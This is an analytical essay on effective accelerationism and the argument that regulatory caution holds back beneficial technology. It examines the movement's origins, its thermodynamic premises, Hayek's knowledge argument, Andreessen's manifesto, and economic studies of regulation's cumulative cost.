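# Effective accelerationism and the argument that too much caution holds back beneficial technology

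## What effective accelerationism is and what it objects to

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022 and calls for faster technological progress, above all in artificial intelligence (AI). Its members oppose most restrictions on new technology and regard people who want to slow AI down for safety as their chief opponents. They rely on an older argument that officials forbid too much because they hear about the injuries a bad technology causes but seldom about the benefits lost when a good one never arrives or arrives late. The injured can be identified and have doctors and lawyers, while the people a missing technology would have helped do not know that they have lost anything.

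### Two errors and the cost of delay

Anyone who decides whether to allow a new technology can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is restricting a technology that would have done more good than harm, and a missed hazard is approving one that does more harm than good. Even a regulator who eventually decides correctly may impose a cost of delay, meaning the benefits people miss because a useful technology arrives later than it could have.

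Suppose a regulator must decide whether to approve a new heart device now or wait for a two-year trial that would show whether it has a hidden flaw. On current evidence, there is a 90 per cent chance that the device works and would save 1,000 lives a year, and a 10 per cent chance that it is flawed and would kill 3,000 people before doctors noticed and withdrew it. Approving it now would lead to 300 expected deaths, which is 10 per cent of 3,000. Waiting would lead to 1,800, which is 90 per cent of the 2,000 people a working device would have saved during the trial. The cautious choice therefore leads to six times as many expected deaths, but the public would be less likely to notice them because they would be recorded as ordinary heart deaths, whereas deaths caused by the device would make headlines.

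Different numbers would change the answer. A conclusive trial that took four months would lead to 300 expected deaths, the same as approval without a trial, and a shorter trial would be better than immediate approval. The example also assumes that doctors can withdraw the device once they see the damage. If the disaster would kill everyone alive, about eight billion people, instead of 3,000, the two-year wait would save more expected lives than it lost at any chance of disaster above about one in four million. Much of the quarrel over AI is therefore about whether existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, is real.

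The European Environment Agency made nearly the opposite claim about visibility at the start of *Late lessons from early warnings*, its 2001 study of hazards such as radiation, asbestos and ozone-depleting chemicals. It wrote that prevention has tangible, short-term costs that fall on identifiable people, while the costs of failing to act are vaguer, more widely spread and slower to appear. Asbestos fits this pattern. Bobbert (2025), in *Environmental damage, climate change and the precautionary principle from an ethical perspective*, points out that the first clear warning came in 1898, but authorities took precautions only half a century later, and then gradually.

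Both observations can be true, because they concern different harms. A crash or a poisoned batch of medicine is sudden and has an obvious culprit. A cancer that appears thirty years after exposure develops slowly and has no obvious culprit, and the company that already sells the product knows exactly what a ban would cost it. This suggests that officials are probably too cautious about new products that fail suddenly and not cautious enough about established products that do their damage slowly. Accelerationists make the stronger claim that officials lean towards caution nearly everywhere.

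### Where the movement and its name came from

Four people writing as Beff Jezos, bayeslord, zestular and creatine_cycle set out effective accelerationism in a newsletter in May 2022. Jezos announced it on Twitter the same month and later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious provocation, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, and many of whom rank AI among the gravest dangers to humanity. Jezos also dismissed the movement's charitable side. "Giving money to charity is a waste," he wrote in a post that Mother Jones quoted, and he advised people to invest in start-ups instead.

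The second half of the name leads back to the British philosopher Nick Land, who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Land held that capitalism and technology feed each other in a runaway process that no one steers. "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master," writes Land, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*. The critic Benjamin Noys coined the word "accelerationism" in 2010 for an earlier French strand of this thinking and later extended it to Land. (Security agencies use the same word for far-right terrorists who hope to hasten the collapse of society. E/acc has nothing to do with them.)

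In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), Beff Jezos and bayeslord credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. They differ from Land mostly in the outcome they expect. In *The no-human future* (2026), the philosopher Vincent Lê describes Land's original doctrine as an ecstatic philosophy of human extinction, whereas e/acc's followers expect the same process to cure poverty, war and climate change. Land still disagrees with them. "The acceleration isn't progress," he told an interviewer in October 2025, in Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*. But the contrast is less sharp than Lê suggests, since Beff Jezos and bayeslord also profess no particular loyalty to biological life and expect intelligence to move to other materials.

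Few people knew who Beff Jezos was until December 2023, when *Forbes* identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, an AI hardware company. Verdon was giving interviews under his own name by the time *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (Mollman, 2023) appeared. The label "e/acc" had already spread well beyond its inventors. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm has invested in dozens of AI companies, added it to his Twitter profile, as did Garry Tan, head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. *The New Atlantis* also counts a co-founder of the software company Notion and the science investor Jim O'Neill among the movement's sympathisers.

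In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work for at least six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than a thousand people signed it at the outset, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field. The New Atlantis explains e/acc's growth largely as a reaction to technologists calling for limits on their own work before it had done demonstrable harm. E/acc's followers call people who want such limits "decels", short for decelerationists.

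The founders object to policy guided mainly by fear and to any central authority deciding what everyone else may build. They argue that heavy regulation reduces the variety of things people try, and therefore the chance that someone finds what works. They do not object to safety engineering itself. "We think reliability engineering is valuable work," bayeslord wrote, adding that he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

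### Safetyism and the precautionary principle

Critics of caution often call the attitude they oppose safetyism. Greg Lukianoff, a free-speech lawyer, and Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, popularised the word in *The Coddling of the American Mind*, their 2018 book about American universities and the protection of students from upsetting ideas. They used it to mean a culture that treats safety as a sacred value and refuses to trade it off against anything else. Writers on technology have since applied the word to regulators and AI researchers. The accusation needs evidence in each case, because an agency that weighs a technology's risks against its benefits and then rejects it may be mistaken, but that is not safetyism in Lukianoff and Haidt's sense.

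The precautionary principle is a more definite target, although the name covers two quite different rules. The weak form appears in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations environment conference. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This rule does not require bans, and because the measures must be cost-effective, governments can take into account the benefits lost through delay.

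The strong form of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof from the public to the proponent of an activity. A group of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners called for this shift in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Taken literally, the demand has no limit, because a potential polluter who must show that an activity causes no harm has to prove a negative. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Groundwater Protection in Selected Countries* calls this impossible, but notes that the rule spares the regulator a great deal of work. In practice, societies apply the strong form selectively. The economist John Quiggin (2023), replying to Andreessen, observes that there is wide support for requiring proof of safety in advance for new medicines and hardly any for requiring it for new restaurant menus. He thinks the useful question is which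 domains deserve the rule.

Official texts switch between the two forms of the precautionary principle, which helps explain why its defenders and critics often argue about different versions of it. Bobbert quotes a European Commission summary under which the principle "allows or requires" protective measures under uncertainty, and a European Parliament briefing under which a potentially harmful action "should not be applied until" further evidence arrives. Defenders can accurately cite the Commission's "allows", and critics the Parliament's wording.

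Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, calls the precautionary principle an enemy and says it was invented to prevent the large-scale use of civilian nuclear power. The history does not support this claim. The German term is *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly "foresight principle", and Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, finds it in German clean-air legislation of the 1960s and 1970s. Bobbert points to the West German government's first environmental programme, of 1971, which aimed to prevent future damage through planning instead of merely reacting to it, and to the Federal Immission Control Act of 1974, a law on air pollution and similar nuisances. Concern about dirty air and dying forests drove much of this. *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* (1994) opens with Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen's view that the idea grew out of German democratic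 socialism in the 1930s, an odd date given that the Nazis banned the Social Democrats in 1933. She, too, traces it to something other than nuclear power, namely good household management.

Germany's Atomic Energy Act of 1959 made *Vorsorge* against damage a condition for licensing a reactor, but the statute's first stated purpose was to promote nuclear power. Bobbert distinguishes precaution, which deals with uncertain risks, from ordinary hazard prevention, which deals with known ones, and uses nuclear plants as the example of hazard prevention. Aronson dates the principle's first appearance in English-language documents to 1982, after American utilities had stopped ordering new reactors. Regulators can act on an idea before it has an English name, and opponents of nuclear power may have found the principle useful later. Who invented the phrase also doesn't settle whether caution of any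 kind held nuclear power back.

### Three positions that share a label

McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing factions where outsiders tend to see two sides. The accelerationist camp, here meaning anyone who argues for developing technology faster, is just as mixed. It includes at least three positions, each of which needs different evidence to support it.

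E/acc proper is the founders' doctrine that the growth of intelligence and energy use follows a tendency built into physics, and that people should speed it up. The doctrine comes with confidence that the danger is small. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Émile Torres, a critic of the movement, quotes Verdon as giving an AI-caused existential catastrophe a "zero or near zero probability". The history of regulation has little bearing on this position. If the physics were right, acceleration would be good even if drug regulators had judged every drug perfectly, and examples of foolish reactor rules would not show that AI is harmless.

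Techno-optimism, a broader and more familiar view, holds that technology is the main source of human welfare and that rich societies have become too timid about it. Andreessen mostly belongs here, despite the label on his profile, because he judges the whole enterprise by what it does for people and calls it perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is". Milder relatives include progress studies, a field that the economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison called for in 2019, and the abundance movement, whose supporters want to clear institutional obstacles to housing, clean energy and scientific research. The argument depends heavily on history, since it claims that restrictions have, on balance, done more harm than they prevented.

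Many people hold only the narrow view that a particular rule works badly. A doctor may think that a certain kind of trial takes too long, or an engineer that a radiation limit is stricter than the evidence warrants, without having any opinion about the universe or technology in general. Either could consistently want tight controls on AI. The narrow view is the easiest of the three to establish, and accelerationist writers often use it to make their broader claims seem credible. An essay may begin with one bad rule about reactors and end by opposing rules for AI, but getting from one to the other requires a separate argument.

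### Four questions for each case

Accelerationists and their critics argue from mostly the same cases, including nuclear power, new medicines, genetically modified rice, leaded petrol, self-driving cars and now AI. For each case, it helps to ask first what people held back and for how long. "Nuclear power" could mean reactors that utilities cancelled, designs that no one licensed or plants that opened late and over budget, and each of these involves a different loss.

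The next question is whether caution caused the slowdown. Technologies also stall because they are too expensive, because demand falls or because they do not yet work, and a rule that arrived at the same time as the slowdown may have had little to do with it. Calculating the lives or money lost to the delay then requires an estimate of what would have happened without the restriction. Such estimates are only as good as their assumptions about how fast and how widely people would have adopted the technology.

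The last question is what harm the restriction prevented, and accelerationist accounts tend to skip it. A prevented accident is as invisible as a missed cure. Nobody can identify the patients who would have died if an unsafe drug had been sold, so anyone who counts the unseen victims of delay has to make the same effort to count these patients.

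## The founding notes of 2022 and the argument from physics

Guillaume Verdon decided to try philosophy when he had two weeks of holiday left before founding his company. In July 2022, he and bayeslord published a list of points that runs from the origin of life to the case against regulating AI. E/acc's claim to be more than an attitude depends largely on this list, whose opening argument from physics is much weaker than the economic argument near the end.

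### The steps of the argument

The founders, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, begin with free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do useful work, and entropy, which physicists often describe as disorder. A living thing takes in free energy and gives off heat, which raises the entropy of its surroundings. They write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. On this view, life replicates because more copies burn more energy, and evolution is a special case of the same principle. Intelligence is a faster version, since an animal that recognises patterns can find new food within its own lifetime.

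The founders then describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism directs resources to the ones that prove useful, so the founders call it a form of intelligence too. They argue that regulation suppresses the variety this process depends on, and conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help civilisation grow.

In the early steps of the argument, matter turns free energy into entropy, but by the end civilisation turns free energy into "utility". Unlike entropy, which is a physical quantity, utility depends on what somebody wants. The founders never justify replacing entropy with utility, although without that change they have no reason to call the process good.

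### What England's work shows

The founders take their physics from Jeremy England, who developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, worked out the least heat that a living thing must release when it copies itself. He compared the copying with its reverse. When a bacterium divides, one cell becomes two, and the reverse would require one of the two to fall apart into the food that built it. The less likely the reverse is, the more heat the division has to release:

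β⟨ΔQ⟩ + ln π(II→I) + ΔS ≥ 0

Here ⟨ΔQ⟩ is the average heat released, β is one divided by the temperature in units of energy, π(II→I) is the probability that two cells go back to being one in the time a division takes, and ΔS is the change in entropy inside the system. The logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number, so the heat must be large enough to offset it. England calculated that the gut bacterium *E. coli* releases less than three times this minimum amount of heat.

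This is a minimum requirement and does not imply a tendency to use more energy. An airliner needs a certain amount of fuel to cross the Atlantic, but airlines do not try to burn as much as they can. England thought it remarkable that the bacterium wasted so little.

His formula also shows a trade-off that fits poorly with e/acc. As *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) explains, releasing more heat allows faster growth, but greater durability and organisation lower the maximum growth rate. England's example was an RNA molecule that copies itself in about an hour. The reaction releases roughly 10 kilocalories per mole, against a minimum of 7. DNA is far more durable, so it would have to release at least 16 to copy itself as quickly by the same reaction, which cannot supply that much.

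England went further in his later work on "dissipative adaptation". He and his co-authors argued in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014) that when an outside source keeps feeding energy into a system, the system should tend to pass through states that are unusually good at absorbing and dissipating it. The founders therefore had some basis for their reading. But the underlying equation compares a process only with its reverse. A process that releases ten units of heat (each unit being the temperature multiplied by Boltzmann's constant) is about 22,000 times as likely as the same process running backwards, which is probably where the founders got "exponentially". The ratio does not show whether the process is more likely than a different one that releases less heat.

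Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, raises this objection, which he credits to an anonymous referee. He also cites a simulated chemical system, built by England and two colleagues, that became worse at absorbing energy. England explains how this can happen in Mindscape's *Jeremy England on Biology, Thermodynamics, and the Bible*, where he compares a driven system to a ball in a mountain range where some slopes have ski lifts. A lift can carry the ball over a ridge, and if there is no lift on the far side, the ball stays there. The energy it absorbed explains how it reached the new valley, but that valley may have good lifts or none. When the host, the physicist Sean Carroll, asked what rule requires a system to absorb energy as fast as possible, England replied that there is no such rule.

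The simulations that support England's theory are interesting but modest. Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* (2017) describes a virtual soup of 25 chemicals that reached rare states of extreme energy use four times as often as the researchers expected by chance. But the soup often settled into equilibrium instead. England told the magazine he was not claiming to know where life came from. Eugene Shakhnovich, a chemist who had supervised him as an undergraduate, called any claim about biology "pure and shameless speculations".

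Some physicists do defend a principle closer to the one the founders need. Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, connected two vials of silver particles in alcohol to the same power supply. Usually only one vial formed a well-conducting chain, because its current reduced the voltage available to the other. They suggest that the same law could push civilisations up the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they harness and which Verdon uses as his measure of progress. They acknowledge that the principle is heavily debated and not generally accepted. Even if it holds for silver particles, an experiment with two vials is weak evidence about civilisations. It is also a poor argument for free competition, since the chain in one vial usually prevented a similar chain from forming in the other.

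### Fisher's theorem and the value of variety

Beff Jezos and bayeslord support their case for variety with a theorem that the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Fisher showed that natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate set by the heritable variance in fitness, which measures how widely its members differ in the fitness they inherit. For organisms that copy themselves exactly, the gain in one generation is the variance divided by the mean fitness.

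Suppose a population has two equal groups, whose members leave 1.0 and 1.2 offspring on average. The mean fitness is 1.1, and each group is 0.1 away from it, so the variance is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. The mean should therefore rise by 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009, in one generation. Counting the offspring confirms this. The fitter group now makes up 1.2/2.2 (54.5 per cent) of the population, and the new mean is 1.109. If everyone had the same fitness, the variance would be zero and selection would not change the mean.

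Selection also uses up variety. After ten generations, the fitter group makes up 86 per cent of the population and the variance has roughly halved, so further progress needs new variants. This is a reasonable argument for letting people experiment, but more variance is not always better. If the weaker group left 0.8 offspring instead of 1.0, the variance would be four times as large, and the mean would rise faster because there would be more failures to eliminate. However, it would rise only from 1.0 to 1.04 in a generation, still well below 1.109.

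"Fitness" here means only reproduction. Fisher's theorem could equally describe the spread of antibiotic-resistant bacteria through a hospital. For companies, the nearest equivalent is survival and growth, and a cigarette manufacturer can do well at both. A safety law may reduce the variety of products on sale, but it may also change which kinds of company prosper, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the companies that would have prospered without the law.

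### From what happens to what is good

David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. The founders do this when they go from a tendency in nature to the "will of the universe". A commenter on their post imagined a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor's advice would be terrible even if the biology behind it were correct.

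I think Hume's objection defeats the argument from physics even if every equation is right. The objection does not show that growth is bad. People may want cheap energy and longer lives for ordinary human reasons, but then the case for growth rests on those reasons, and the thermodynamics adds nothing to it.

Verdon responds on the moral side in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu. He argues that pleasure and pain are noisy signals of whether an organism is likely to survive, so morality should measure persistence directly, in physical units. He says suffering is "not even an objective thing" in physics. But being easy to measure doesn't make a quantity morally important. On this account, chronic pain that doesn't threaten a patient's life would be a false signal, and few patients would agree that it therefore doesn't count.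 Persistence is also a different goal from burning energy, since a diamond can last for billions of years while using almost no energy.

The more common e/acc reply is that resistance is futile. "You don't actually have the power to stop progress," Verdon told Manifold, and he sums up the choice as "accelerate or die". But later in the same interview he said that "the world is way more steerable than you think", when describing his wish to steer policy and public opinion. He also fears that his opponents could create a world government that controls AI. E/acc would have little to campaign against if that were impossible, but if it is possible, then so is slowing down, and people have to decide whether it is wise.

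A better version of the reply relies on competition rather than physics. In Hsu's example, if everyone else stopped building AI and Singapore carried on, Singapore would win. This is a serious practical problem, but it depends on whether governments can make and enforce agreements, which thermodynamics cannot settle. Governments did agree in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but substitutes existed, and nobody expected those chemicals to decide which country would dominate the century.

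### The argument that survives without the physics

The founders' best argument comes from economics. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner can run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows what customers on one street want this week, and much of that knowledge never reaches a ministry. Prices let people respond to one another's knowledge without anyone collecting it all. Beff Jezos and bayeslord restate this in engineering terms, arguing that officials use crude models to steer a chaotic system, that information degrades on its way up the hierarchy, and that corruption at the top spreads to everything below.

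This argument does not depend on dissipative adaptation, and it is a good reason to doubt that an agency could choose the best uses of AI in advance or predict which of a hundred start-ups deserves to survive. Verdon told Manifold that he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is important. Because few "bits of information" reach the top, he said, only a few "bits of control" should come back down, much as a central bank sets one interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. He said some AI regulation might be acceptable, but he thought none of the current proposals had the right scope and preferred no regulation for now.

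Trial and error works only if people survive the errors. Speaking for Verdon's opponents, Hsu said they would accept as much variety as possible, provided that the risk of a disaster for humanity stayed very low. Verdon answered that "you can't make that trade", because the extreme outcomes are also where breakthroughs come from. Investors often make a similar trade. A fund that backs a hundred start-ups can lose no more than it put in, while its gains have no fixed limit, and if one company goes bankrupt, the other ninety-nine can carry on. But an accident that destroyed civilisation would end every experiment. If each of a hundred experiments had a 1 per cent chance of causing such an accident, the chance of getting through them all would be about 37 per cent.

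Hayek's argument also depends on feedback. Prices discourage a harmful product when its maker has to pay for the harm, through lost customers or lawsuits, but nobody could collect damages after an extinction. A company that does not understand its own system is also no better placed than a regulator to know that it is safe. Hayek's argument does not rule out simple bans, either. He wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that bans on certain poisons were compatible with a competitive economy. A ban on one dangerous experiment takes very few bits of control, by Verdon's own standard.

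Verdon's strongest answer is that central control could be the irreversible error. He argues that a single authority over all advanced AI would attract people who want power, and that whoever captured it might never have to give it up. This danger is real and is a strong argument against a world government with a monopoly on AI, but a much weaker one against a national law that requires safety tests, because the next parliament can repeal it.

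### Whether people are part of the goal

Accelerationists also disagree about whom progress is for. Beff Jezos and bayeslord profess no special loyalty to biological life. They write that some in the movement, including Jezos, are post-humanists who think intelligence must leave biology behind to reach the stars. Andreessen, by contrast, writes in his manifesto that "all the machines work for us". In a 2025 podcast, *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, he says AI is best understood as code.

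The two camps can oppose the same bill while wanting incompatible outcomes. If machines replaced humanity and then harnessed the energy of the whole galaxy, Andreessen's hopes would have failed completely, but progress by the founders' main measure would be at a record high. So when an accelerationist says that AI will turn out well, it matters which outcome he means.

Verdon's present position lies somewhere between the two. He told Manifold that he wants a symbiosis in which AI helps people live longer and improve their own genes, and he thinks biological brains still have much unused potential. But he also wants a morality that doesn't favour one material over another, and he predicts that humans who stay as they are will gradually "die out". He expects some people to change their genes, some to merge with machines, and some machines to develop separately, and he says he is at peace with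 all of it. He compares critics who find this insufficiently human-centred to the people who yelled at Galileo. The comparison doesn't quite work, because Galileo corrected a mistake about where the Earth is, which didn't require anyone to care less about its inhabitants.

Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) supports the movement but questions its foundations. It agrees that people should align themselves with the will of the universe and eventually leave biology behind, but says that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics, perhaps very different from today's. The lack of an explanation for consciousness matters most for the post-humanists. The founders assume that consciousness appears once intelligence is large and complex enough, and they dismiss the worry about "zombie" machines, which would be intelligent without experiencing anything,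 because they think conscious ones would outcompete them. They offer no evidence for either claim. If they are wrong, a civilisation could reach the top of the Kardashev scale with no conscious beings left in it.

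## The Techno-Optimist Manifesto and the claim that caution costs growth

In his October 2023 manifesto, Andreessen argues that technology makes people richer, so holding it back makes them poorer. This case for acceleration doesn't depend on thermodynamics or a theory of consciousness, and economists can check much of it against figures for growth, profits and the number of federal rules.

### The steps of the economic argument

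The essay is mostly a list of sentences that begin "We believe", so readers have to piece together the argument themselves. That argument is roughly as follows.

1. An economy can grow in only three ways: through more people, more natural resources or better technology.
2. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resource use has limits, so technology is the only source of growth that can last.
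3. Nearly everything else people value depends on growth.
4. The creators of a technology keep about 2 per cent of the value it produces, and everyone else gets the rest.
5. Restricting the creators therefore mostly hurts everyone else.

The manifesto's list of sources of growth leaves out machinery, buildings and education, which economists normally include. This omission does little to weaken its argument, because each extra machine adds less output than the one before, so investment without new ideas eventually stops raising living standards. The economist Robert Solow calculated in 1957 that technical change accounted for about seven eighths of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949.

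Technology in general can be the source of growth even if some technologies do more harm than good, and a rule that stopped only the harmful ones would make people better off. To conclude that caution slows growth, Andreessen also needs to show that actual restrictions mostly stop the good ones. He gives a few examples, such as the claim that bad ideas "effectively outlawed" nuclear fission. He also attacks experts and pessimists, and calls deaths from slowing AI "a form of murder". None of this is an estimate of what regulation costs the economy.

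### What the 2 per cent measures

The figure comes from a 2004 working paper by William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change. He extended the work to separate industries in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005). Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are the extra profits a company earns by innovating. The alchemist in the title learns to turn lead into gold and expects to get rich, forgetting that gold will soon be as cheap as lead.

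Nordhaus used data on American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001. He treated productivity growth as the benefit of innovation and estimated how much of it companies kept as profit instead of passing on through lower prices. He estimated that they initially kept about 7 per cent and that competition reduced this share by about 20 per cent a year.

Suppose an invention saves society $100 a year for ever. The inventor earns $7 in the first year, but those earnings fall by 20 per cent a year, to about $2.30 by the sixth. If future money is worth 9 per cent less for each year of waiting, the inventor's profits are worth about 2.2 per cent of the total benefit, which is the share Nordhaus reported. The rate of decline was a judgement, but even at 5 per cent a year the inventor would keep only about 4.5 per cent of the benefit.

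Andreessen reports the number correctly, and his broad point is well supported. The data end before the rise of today's largest technology companies, which may keep a larger share of the benefit. But even if they kept ten times the share in the data, other people would receive more than three quarters of the benefit.

However, the estimate does not count uncompensated harms. Productivity statistics compare what businesses sell with the labour and capital they use, so a factory that poisons a river has the same measured productivity as a clean one with equal sales and costs. The 98 per cent that "goes to society" is therefore a share of the measured gains, before subtracting the damage. It is also an average over the whole economy, mostly reflecting ordinary improvements that no regulator wanted to stop, which makes it a poor guide to whether a particular risky technology should be allowed.

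The small share that inventors receive supports subsidies for invention at least as directly as it supports fewer rules. If inventors get only 2 per cent of what their work is worth, companies will do too little research, and economists usually take this as a reason for public money. Andreessen need not object, since he wants markets to generate the wealth that pays for basic research.

### How slower growth adds up

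The claim that caution slows growth is much more serious than the claim that compliance is expensive, because losses from slower growth accumulate. If a rule wastes 1 per cent of output every year, the loss stays at 1 per cent. A rule that cuts annual growth by a tenth of a percentage point does less harm at first, but after 32 years it has made the economy about 3 per cent smaller, and the loss continues to grow.

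The claim that caution costs growth also concerns the accumulation of rules more than any single rule. *Federal Regulation Is Not the Cause of Declining Dynamism* (Marginal Revolution, 2018) opens with a passage in which the economist Michael Mandel calls this the "pebble in the stream" effect. One pebble doesn't block a stream, but a hundred can dam it, and nobody can say which one was to blame. Similarly, each rule could pass its own cost-benefit test even if the rules together did serious damage.

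Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto produced the best-known estimate of that damage in *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations* (2020). They used RegData, a database that counts words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations and estimates which industries each passage affects. They combined it with figures for 22 American industries from 1977 to 2012 and fitted a model in which growth comes from companies' investment in better products and methods, so rules can change the growth rate by changing how much companies invest. They estimated that growth would have been about 0.8 percentage points a year faster if regulation had stayed at its 1980 level.

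Take an economy that would grow by 3 per cent a year without the extra rules and grows by 2.2 per cent with them. After 32 years, its size relative to the freer economy is

(1.022 / 1.03)³² ≈ 0.78

so it is about 22 per cent smaller. Put the other way round, the freer economy is about 28 per cent larger. Coffey and his colleagues' own estimate is that the American economy would have been nearly 25 per cent larger in 2012, which makes the actual economy about 20 per cent smaller than it could have been. A gap of that size needs only about 0.7 points a year, so rounding probably explains most of the difference. In money, they put the loss at $4 trillion in 2012, or about $13,000 for every American.

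This would be an enormous loss, but the figure depends heavily on the model. Nobody can observe how America would have grown under the regulations of 1980, and a small error in the estimated effect on investment compounds over 32 years. Other estimates based on national totals differ widely. John Dawson and John Seater, who measured regulation by counting pages, concluded in 2013 that it had reduced annual growth by about two percentage points since 1949, which would mean that Americans could have been more than three times as rich.

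A 2014 report for the National Association of Manufacturers, by contrast, put the cost of all federal regulation in 2012 at about $2 trillion, half of what Coffey and his colleagues attribute to just the rules added since 1980. The Regulatory Review's *Considering Cumulative Regulatory Costs in Economic Analysis* (2019) notes that the Congressional Research Service saw "conceptual and methodological hurdles" in such top-down studies, but concludes that economists should improve the methods rather than give up. That seems right, because the pebble theory is plausible and reviewing one rule at a time cannot test it.

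### A search for the damage in start-up figures

American business has become less dynamic. New establishments fell from 13.7 per cent of the total in 1980 to 11.7 per cent just before the 2008 recession, and companies also created and cut jobs more slowly. Economists call this turnover of businesses and jobs dynamism, and it matters for growth because it tends to move workers and money from worse companies to better ones. If regulation has been holding business back, the decline should be clearest in the most regulated industries.

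Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, used an earlier version of RegData to compare 75 industries from 1999 to 2013. The amount of regulation varied widely, with waste management facing more than ten times as much as couriers. They allowed for fixed differences between industries and for changes that affected the whole economy in a given year, then checked whether start-ups declined more in industries where regulation increased more.

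The two economists found no significant link between regulation and start-ups, job creation or job destruction. They also allowed for delayed effects, companies of different sizes, and rules that reach an industry through its suppliers and customers, and still found no sign of a large harmful effect. Some results suggested the opposite. The simplest explanation is that dynamism fell in almost all industries, whether lightly or heavily regulated. Both economists had expected regulation to be a major cause of the decline, which makes the result more persuasive.

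Goldschlag and Tabarrok's finding does not prove that regulation has no effect. Their main estimate is that doubling an industry's regulation would raise its start-up rate by about half a percentage point, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about one point to a rise of nearly two. A fall of one point would matter because the average rate was 10.6 per cent. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Beata Javorcik added that regulators may be drawn to fast-growing industries, which would hide some of the harm.

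James Bailey and Diana Thomas, also using RegData, found that 10 per cent more regulation was associated with 0.5 per cent fewer new firms and 0.9 per cent less hiring. In *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism*, Chambers, McLaughlin and Sherouse (2020) attributed the disagreement between this study and Goldschlag and Tabarrok's to the choice of measure. Bailey and Thomas looked at the number of new firms, while Goldschlag and Tabarrok looked at new establishments as a share of existing ones.

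The choice changes what counts as an equal effect. If new firms make up 4 per cent of one industry and 10 per cent of another, and new rules lower both rates by two points, the first industry loses half its new firms and the second loses a fifth. If the same rules discourage the same proportion of founders everywhere, a model that estimates a single fall in points for all industries can miss the effect. When Chambers and colleagues let the effect differ between industries and over time, more regulation did go with less dynamism.

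This is a reasonable criticism, though a more flexible model is also more able to fit patterns that arise by chance. McLaughlin helped create RegData and co-wrote the study that produced the 0.8-point estimate, so the studies that find harm are not fully independent. The size of the effect matters more. On Bailey and Thomas's figures, doubling regulation would reduce the number of new firms by a little over 3 per cent, whereas the start-up rate fell by about 15 per cent between 1980 and 2007. Regulation could therefore have contributed to the decline but caused only a small part of it.

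None of this refutes the 0.8-point estimate, which concerns growth rather than dynamism. Existing companies could spend less on research while the start-up rate stayed the same. Coffey and his colleagues also studied a longer period. All these studies measure regulation crudely. They count a "shall" that bans a profitable chemical the same as one that sets the format of a form, and they leave out state and local rules, including most limits on building. The evidence is consistent with a moderate economic cost from accumulated federal rules, but it offers little support for the idea that those rules are the main reason American business slowed down.

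### Ideas that take more people to find

Goldschlag and Tabarrok suggest that the flow of new ideas may have slowed, leaving founders with fewer to build companies on. Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by measuring research productivity, the rate of progress in a field divided by the number of researchers working on it.

Computer chips are their clearest case. For decades, engineers doubled the number of components on a chip about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's Law. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes about an eighteenth as much. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in crop yields, medical research and individual companies. For the economy as a whole, they estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so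 a country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growth steady.

Chips are a useful test because companies can sell denser ones without government approval. Chip factories must follow environmental and workplace rules, but these can hardly explain an eighteenfold change. So some of the slowdown that accelerationists blame on caution would probably have happened anyway, because researchers solved the easier problems first. Medicine is harder to interpret because drug regulation may have made a natural decline worse.

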